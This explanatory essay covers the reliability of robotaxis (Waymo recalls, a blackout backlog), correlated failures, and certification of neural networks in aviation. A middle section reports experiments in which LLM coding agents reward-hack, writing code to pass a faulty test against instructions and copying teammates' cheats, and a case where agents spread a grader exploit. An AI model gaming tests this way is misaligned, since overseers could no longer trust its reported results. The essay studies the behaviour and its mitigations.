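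The method also assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same. "School bus" may be too broad a category for this to hold. In the case that led to the first investigation, the Waymo came out of a side street and turned across the front of the bus. A car that reliably stops behind a bus could still fail at a junction like this, and if the new city has more of them, the failure rate for "school buses" would rise without any change in the software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied by place.

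The recalls involve different kinds of change. School buses were a known situation, and Waymo had written a feature for them. The start of term does not explain why the first known case came in late September, because Texas and Georgia schools reopen in August. By Waymo's account, a software change raised the failure rate around school buses, which remained about the same share of the situations its cars met. Freeway service changed the mix of situations by adding closed freeway lanes, which cars don't meet on city streets. Of all these situations, an officer who gives a signal and then disappears behind something is the most likely to have been missing from the tests, even if the tests included many officers in full view.

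### The same flaw in every car

Waymo estimated in its filings for the school-bus and freeway recalls that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, which is normal for software. One person driving past a school bus is hardly evidence about what the next driver will do, but if one Waymo makes a mistake, another with the same software will probably make it in the same conditions, as the seven cars did on 18 May.

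Such a failure is systematic, meaning that the design causes it whenever certain conditions occur. It may not happen at every school bus, because the software also has to class the car as blocking the bus, which depends on details such as where the car stops. To someone who cannot see those details, the failure seems to occur randomly at some fraction of buses. The uncertainty is still mostly epistemic, and Waymo's engineers removed much of it within weeks by studying the recorded events.

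With a flaw of this kind, another 10 million miles without a school bus would improve the fleet's average but would not reduce the danger to the next bus. Driving past more buses would cause proportionally more violations. Seven cars that drive through the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one car would.

Shared software also makes it faster to correct a whole fleet. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars in 12 days, and nobody could correct 3,000 careless human drivers that quickly. This makes it more important to know whether the update worked.

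### Whether the repairs worked

Even if most incidents came after the fix, we can't tell whether it failed without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it. In an invented case, there are 20 violations before a fix and 30 after it, so 60% come after. If the cars met 10,000 stopped buses before the fix and 60,000 after, the violation rate fell from 0.2% to 0.05%, a reduction of three quarters. If they met 10,000 in both periods, the rate rose by half.

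The real periods before and after the fix were also unequal. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished installing the fix, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If the later violations fell mostly between mid-November and the end of March, they were spread over about 15 weeks of school term. The weekly rate then fell by about 40% if just over half of all the violations came after the fix, but nearly doubled if three quarters did. The fleet was probably growing too, which would make the change in the rate per bus encountered more favourable than the change in the weekly rate. NHTSA's phrase "a majority" is therefore too vague to show whether the fix helped.

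In a letter dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and the exact software version involved in each incident. NHTSA could use this information to calculate each version's failure rate per encounter. If a new version passed no buses illegally in 3,000 encounters, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, provided the encounters were varied enough to count as independent.

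Incidents also need to be sorted by cause. On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause.

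The update may therefore have fixed the flaw it targeted while the cars still passed school buses for other reasons. Waymo could test whether it fixed that flaw by replaying the recorded encounters with the new software. But keeping the cars stopped for school buses also depends on the people who answer queries from the cars, and only encounters on the road test the software and those people together.

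The 12 citations Waymo reported came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received about 34 more in the roughly 20 weeks of term between the end of March and early November 2026. Waymo says it received none, which luck cannot explain. If the statement is right, either the cars improved or something else changed, such as how closely the districts were watching or how often the cars drove near schools. But a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and act on it, and the first known case did not lead to one.

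Waymo also said after the update that it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. That is plausible, since many people pass school buses illegally. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. But to show that its cars do better, Waymo would need to compare violations per bus for its cars and for human drivers in the same places. Doing better than the average driver was not enough for the school district, which asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply.

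The evidence against the June freeway repair is clearer. The filing lists 13 cars that entered construction zones between 11 April and 18 May, and the November recall lists 11 in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, a period of almost equal length. The repair did not eliminate the problem, though it may have reduced the failure rate if the cars met many more closures in the autumn. The two counts are also hard to compare because the 13 cases happened on only three days and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring. In Waymo's favour, it reported no collisions or injuries in the November recall's closed-lane cases, and it extended the freeway ban to states that had not demanded one. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second halt to freeway driving in California in 2026.

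Software repairs are meant to lower the failure rate rₛ, and their effect has to be estimated. Keeping the cars off freeways sets the share wₛ to zero immediately, with no estimate needed. The school district's request would have done much the same for school buses. But cars that never encounter a closed lane produce no evidence about how they would handle one. To justify returning to freeways, Waymo will have to rely on simulations, test tracks and drives with a person at the wheel, which will include only the kinds of closure that testers thought to set up or happened to encounter.

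## Failures that happen together: the San Francisco blackout and cheating among AI agents

The seven Waymos that drove through the same row of cones in May 2026 had the same software flaw. Cars can also fail together because they all need the same help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes needed a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer blocked the streets.

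In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though not all were at dark signals. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). Even if every stop had been at a different dark signal, the cars crossed more than 5,400 others without a long wait. A tester who sent one car through a few dark signals would probably have been satisfied with the result.

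### Why the backlog formed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a city hearing in March 2026 that the company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

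Suppose 20 assistants look after 800 cars, and each request takes one minute to answer. On a normal day, each car sends one request per hour, at a random time. The assistants get about 13 requests a minute and can answer 20. About 6% of requests have to wait, for nine seconds on average.

Then a blackout triples the rate, to one request for every 20 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can answer. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the system settles with 400 cars driving and 400 standing still, each for 20 minutes. In general, if N cars each send a request after T minutes of driving and the assistants can answer c requests a minute, an overloaded system settles at a wait of

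N/c − T

minutes. With 1,600 cars the wait would be an hour, and there would still be only 400 cars moving. Every car beyond the first 400 adds to the obstruction.

A real queue can be worse than this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Some Waymos were also blocking others, so the assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith thinks setting such priorities is hard for a company that treats each car as independent.

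The blackout also overloaded the other ways of getting a car moved. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls from the city's emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo blocked it. Police officers and firefighters can move a car themselves, but the fire department had 58% more calls than on an average day.

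The city and the company disagree about the early hours. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble until requests surged at about 5 pm, and it suspended the service at 5:55. But the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, had to move a Waymo that was in their way. This suggests that a company watching only its own queue could notice the problem late, though a single blocked fire engine does not prove that a backlog already existed.

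### Critics and repairs

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco blackout did not look like a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars got into difficulty. Koopman is right that Waymo could not help enough cars, but the software determined when cars requested help, and Waymo's main repair was to change when they do so.

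Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo product director told the hearing that cars in that region no longer need to ask a remote assistant at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent a repeat of the surge, but it also removes a human check from hundreds of cars at once, so if such an instruction is wrong, it will be wrong for all of them.

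Koopman also called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025), and the evidence supports him. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants, and a paper Wansley co-wrote in October 2025 proposed requiring robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. The blackout was therefore not a case of ontological uncertainty, at least for people who study these fleets. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal (2025) that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman wants proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

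California has partly addressed this problem. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

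Preparing a fleet for blackouts does not prepare it for other events that can stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks show, and many people there lost phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In Wuhan, China, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the road on 31 March 2026. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure", and Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

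### Two checks are rarely a thousand times better than one

Safety cases often rely on several layers of protection. Suppose two checks each miss one failure in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure one time in a million. Now suppose that a fraction β of each check's misses comes from a cause that defeats both. If p is the miss rate of each check, the joint miss rate is

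βp + (1 − β)²p².

If p is one in 1,000 and β is one tenth, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The second check therefore reduces the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold. A third check with the same weakness would still leave the rate at one in 10,000.

Testing each check separately cannot reveal the shared cause. A tester who ran both checks on the same 10,000 known failures would expect each to miss about ten. The chance that both would miss at least one of the same failures is 1% if the checks are independent and 63% if they share a tenth of their misses on average. One joint miss is therefore strong evidence against independence, but finding none is only weak evidence for it.

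Dependence also shrinks the evidence from a test. If n results come in groups of m, and any two results in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. This is the effective sample size. For 1,000 results in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, it is 1,000/4.8, or about 208. If none of the 1,000 is a failure, the rule of three then puts the failure rate below about 1.4% instead of 0.3%. Even with unlimited results in each of the 50 groups, the effective sample size never exceeds 50/0.2, or 250, so the tester needs more groups, just as a chatbot's tester needs more wordings.

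### How cheating spreads among agents

Cars that fail together in a blackout share an outside cause, but agents that work together can also cause one another's failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents ran on six frontier models, and Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and predictions in advance.

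Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

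In the team experiments, agents could open a file of code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most of these experiments, an automatic label marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so cheats were marked "accepted" and honest solutions "rejected". The main results below come from several experiments with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
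| --- | --- |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| Network of 256, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| Network of 256, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

The contrast between 94% and 4% probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents in the live teams may have been more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, which would explain both the first cheats and many of the later ones. A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence, 30 cheated.

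In a cleaner comparison, Vaid planted the cheats. With no cheat in the file, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat 96% did. The share for gpt-4.1 went up from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's went up from 17% to 58%. The effect is smaller than in the headline figures but still very large.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy the cheat because they treat the label as permission, or simply because the file shows them a method that works. Both probably play a part. When the file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But the example seems to matter too, since the AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The reviewer was excellent at filtering finished work but did much less to stop agents from cheating, because the rejected code stayed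 where other agents could read it.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the file already marked it as accepted.

### Contagion in the networks

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they did post warnings, the share was 12% by that later round.

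Some of this cheating arose independently of the planted cheater. At most six of the 191 live agents in a network (about 3%) could see its code, but 11% cheated in the next round. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty file. This suggests that the faulty test was a common cause that could start cheating in several places at once. Copying then added to it, and the 44% and 2% in the table include both effects.

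The thousands of agents were also grouped into 12 networks, so they can't be counted as independent trials. With 191 live agents in a group, a correlation of just 0.02 between them reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 4.8, as much as a correlation of 0.2 does in groups of 20. Vaid's other experiments mostly used 84 agents per condition, with six attempts at each of 14 problems. The statistical tests allow for differences between the problems, and results this large would hold even with a much smaller sample. But most of the experiments used at most 20 problems, and all the problems were programming tasks with the same kind of faulty test, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work.

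Outside controlled experiments, cheating that spreads between agents is harder to distinguish from a shared tendency to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a message board. However, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread.

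### Copies, diversity and isolation

Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together because they have the same weights and so, like Waymos with the same software, tend to fail on the same inputs. Random sampling makes only some of them respond differently. Copies may also find one another's work unusually persuasive. Vaid's agents copied a cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Checks by a model with the same weights can still work. The reviewer that caught 171 of 172 cheats was itself a copy of gpt-5.6-luna.

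Using different models can reduce the shared part, β, if the models fail differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But all five OpenAI models and two open models became more likely to cheat, so a team of those seven could still have failed together. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A developer cannot assume that different models fail independently and has to test them on the same cases to see how often they fail together.

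Isolating agents reduces copying. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so the cheating did not always persist.

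Isolation also prevents agents from building on one another's honest work. Google DeepMind had 100 agents share a library while they worked on 71 open mathematical problems, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) recounts. They correctly solved 37 in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader, the exploit spread through the library, and the agents used it to pass the other 34 in 27 minutes. All 34 false passes came from that one flaw. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which is less drastic than full isolation.

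Limiting the size of a fleet reduces how much can go wrong at once, though it doesn't make a common cause rarer. In the invented blackout, 20 assistants could keep at most 400 cars moving, so a company with 800 would have to halve its fleet, double its staff or halve the number of requests. Waymo did reduce its fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams before the company paused the service. A permanent limit would mean fewer trips in cars that have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so a limit for storms and other emergencies seems easier to justify.

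For agents, the equivalent is to split a large group into teams with separate files. If 256 agents work in 16 teams of 16, cheating can spread from one agent to only 15 others. This helps only if agents rarely cheat unprompted. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of doing so, 15% of the teams will contain at least one that does. At 7%, the rate for agents working alone, 69% of the teams will. At 33%, the rate in Vaid's live teams, nearly every team will, and separating them will help very little.

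## Certifying machine learning for aircraft

Waymo learned about its cars' trouble with school buses and closed lanes when they were already carrying passengers. Aviation regulators expect manufacturers to find such problems before an airliner enters service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both require a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be "extremely improbable". This means about one per billion flight hours for each way such a failure could happen.

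Rushby (2011) reconstructs the simple budget behind this figure in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours together. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways. If none of these 100 failures is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can happen at most once in a billion hours.

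Many aircraft types now have much larger fleets. A thousand aircraft flying as much as those in the example would accumulate 100 million hours, and if each of the 100 kinds of failure occurred at the permitted rate, there would be about ten catastrophes. The target is therefore looser than its official explanation, which is that such a failure should not occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Airliners have had far fewer catastrophes of this kind than the budget allows.

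### Why testing cannot show it

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no more than one per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand.

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether this problem could be avoided. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester running 10,000 copies of the system day and night would wait an average of 114 years for one failure. If the trend in the bugs that researchers had found in six programs continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

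Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent. Testers can't rule out joint failures in very reliable software. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

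Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that acts rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take only 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs per second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real time.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. So a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure requires a billion hours of testing without failure. Anyone who wants to test for less time must start with a strong belief that the software is good, and Littlewood and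 Strigini asked what could justify that belief.

The obvious candidate is a development method with a good record. If a method has produced acceptable software in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After 20 successes that is about 95%, which leaves a one-in-22 chance that the next product falls short.

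### Certifying the way software is made

Regulators nevertheless chose to rely on the development method. For development errors, EASA interprets "extremely improbable" as a level of confidence in the development process. The main software standard is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2012. It sorts software into levels by the worst consequence of a failure, and developers must meet more objectives at higher levels.

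| Worst consequence | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |

Level D, for minor failures, has 28 objectives, and Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Engineers write down what the software must do, refine this into detailed requirements, and link every piece of code and every test to the requirement it serves. The tests are deterministic, and engineers know the expected result of each one in advance. They then measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run.

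At Level A, the coverage rule requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning should sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. The tests need three cases: low with the gear up (warning), high with the gear up (no warning), and low with the gear down (no warning). Coverage also reveals unintended functions, because if some code never runs in tests derived from the requirements, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

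Rushby points out that the permitted failure rate at Level A is a hundredth of that at Level B, yet the developer has to meet only one more objective and stricter rules on independent checking. All the objectives concern correctness, and the standard doesn't explain how more evidence of correctness relates to a particular failure rate. One answer, developed by Strigini, Littlewood and others, is that the process supports a claim that the software is perfect, meaning that it has no flaw that could cause an unsafe failure. More thorough work raises the probability that this claim is true.

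In 2011, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He gives some of the credit to the industry's slow pace of change and its careful accident investigations, which a new industry could not obtain by adopting the standard. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The flight-control software had worked as specified, but the specification let it push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Certification under DO-178C checks software against its requirements, but does much less to check whether the requirements are right. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses supporting claims of extremely low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

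### What a neural network breaks

Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, so engineers do not write its rules and cannot link an individual weight to a specific requirement. Code coverage, the share of the code that tests run, is also uninformative, because the same few lines of multiplication and addition run whether the answer is right or wrong. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage, because every input passes through the entire network.

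A neural network on an aircraft can give the same output for the same input, to the last bit. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, the network is a fixed calculation, and the aircraft's computer needs neither the sampling nor the changing batches that make chatbots' answers vary. Machine learning is often called non-deterministic, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European committee writing a standard for it, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI. That description is misleading for the systems this committee is dealing with.

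Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write that the outputs of machine-learning models are "neither random nor unpredictable". *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, similarly says that a deployed model is software and is either correct or incorrect. Butler and Finelli had described ordinary software in the same way. Its failures look random only because the inputs it receives from the world are unpredictable.

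It is harder to know what the network does between tested inputs. Conventional code has the same problem, but engineers can use its requirements and visible structure to decide what to test. With a network, they can instead use the fact that in most common designs the scores change without jumps as the input changes. If a score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, then anywhere between two test points a distance h apart, it is within Lh/2 of its value at the nearer one.

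This works well for small networks. With five inputs and 100 values for each, a complete grid has 10 billion points, which a computer can check in hours. But a small camera image has 10,000 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be 2^10,000 possible images. L may also be too large for the bound to be useful. If the network chooses the action with the highest score, a tiny change can switch the action when two scores are almost tied.

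### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the old evidence with learning assurance, a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. The guidance so far mainly covers offline supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples with known answers and stops learning before installation.

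Developers begin by defining the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model is supposed to work. For a camera that recognises runways, this might include light, weather, distance, angle, runway surface and dirt on the lens. Developers must then collect data that cover the domain and keep separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. They must also record where all the data came from, and these records partly replace traceability.

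A domain with six conditions and five settings for each has 15,625 combinations. Bounding the error rate at 0.1% in every combination would take 3,000 independent, error-free trials in each, or about 47 million images in total. Those images would still not cover any condition the developer had not listed. A developer who tests fewer images has to argue that performance in one combination is evidence of performance in similar ones.

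Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through tests. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. Developers design, train and test the model on powerful office computers, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and test it again. They repeat the tests because the conversion can change the model, for instance if the aircraft's computer stores numbers with fewer digits.

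EASA also asks for a bound on generalisation, the step from examples to new inputs. A textbook version says that, with probability 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where n is the number of independent training examples and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. N matters because a search through more networks is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck. A tiny network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible versions. With a million examples and 95% confidence, its true error could still be 7.4 percentage points above its training error.

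A million fresh test examples give a much tighter limit. If the network gets them all right, the rule of three puts its error rate below three in a million. Both limits hold only if the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in flight. EASA (2024) published the results of a two-year project that looked for better ways to show that data is representative and that models generalise and are robust. In its guidance, EASA still expects a mix of theory and extensive testing, which seems sensible given how weak the formula is.

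### The draft standard and two regulators

The committee's standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, where the engineering standards body SAE International is responsible for it. The first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to Level C. Developers cannot use it for functions that the safety analysis puts at Level A or B.

This limit makes statistical sense. At Level C, a major failure is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and showing that a system meets this standard takes about 300,000 hours without a major failure. One aircraft would need 34 years of continuous flight to reach that total, but 34 aircraft, or a good simulator, could do it in one year. At this level, test results can make up for uncertainty about the development method.

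The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE once planned to publish it by the end of 2025, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Its title has also become more modest, changing from a "process standard" to "guidelines" and now to "considerations".

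EASA is writing binding rules in parallel, partly because the EU's AI Act requires it. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and that comments closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not published its replies. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as standards first and the American one as applications first. The FAA lets a company propose a specific use, and the two then agree on what evidence would be enough. One early case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins replaced a slow algorithm with a small neural network and classified the function as Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA approved the method for showing compliance.

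This was a good first case because the old algorithm can calculate the right answer for any input, so engineers can generate as many test examples as they like. For a system that detects runways in camera images, people have to collect the images and establish what each one shows.

The FAA also objects that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants requirements for measurable properties such as the expected error, the confidence in each output, the sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The formula for development methods supports this objection. Conventional avionics software has decades of projects behind it, but for learned systems n is close to zero, and at n = 0 the formula gives 50%. With so little record for the development process, the case for certification has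 to rest mainly on evidence about the model itself.

Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that companies will have to certify everything twice, and that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft. The duplication is real, though their employers would gain from a single approval. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the leaders of the two agencies plan regular reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

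### What was proved about ACAS Xu

For small networks, mathematical proofs can cover the inputs between those tested. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a system that gives an unmanned aircraft advice on turning to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To fit this into a small computer, researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, including the intruder's distance, direction and speed, and scores five options: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

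The networks consist of simple units that compute max(0, x). Each unit is either off, with output zero, or on, and as long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function. A toy network shows how this allows a proof. Let

y = 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 3. Below x = 1 only the first unit is on, so y = 2x, which is at most 2. Above it both are on, so y = x + 1, which is at most 4. Two short calculations prove that y never exceeds 4 for any of the infinitely many values of x.

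Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there are up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, far too many to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a program that splits the problem into cases only when it has to, and so rules out huge numbers of combinations at once. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that the network follows the rule or finds an input that breaks it.

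Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved for 42 networks that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. They also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn if an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Another property failed, and the program produced an input for which the network gave advice that the property forbids. A further check ran out of time, and one successful proof took about 50 hours. Newer programs solve most of these problems in seconds or minutes.

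A proof of this kind is stronger than any number of passed tests, but it covers only the cases in its statement. The property about head-on intruders doesn't cover one that is 1,900 feet away. Ten properties also don't define good advice. And *Reluplex* calculated with rounded numbers, as the aircraft's computer would, so a proof with very little margin might not hold exactly.

More importantly, each property concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies straight ahead, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. Networks can therefore satisfy most of a list of sensible properties and still fail to prevent collisions.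 The result doesn't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype.

Even a proof about whole encounters would rest on a model of the world. The network receives a distance, and no proof about the network can show that the radar measured it correctly or that the intruder will not turn. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that all formal proofs have this limit, because a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings. Bridge builders allow for errors in that description by adding extra strength, but software has no obvious equivalent. The description of the operating conditions is also unsettled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed operational design domain for pyCASX, a related system that also uses networks for compression,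 than earlier work had for the same task.

### Certifying the parts around the network

Engineers can also protect the aircraft from the network's mistakes instead of certifying the network to the highest level. A simple program called a runtime monitor checks the network's inputs and outputs. If the inputs leave the operational design domain, or the output would take the aircraft outside safe limits, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup. Developers write the monitor and the backup in conventional code and certify them under DO-178C. Aviation has long used backups. The older European guidance *AMJ 25.1309* lists them among the techniques of fail-safe design, and warns that one technique alone is seldom adequate.

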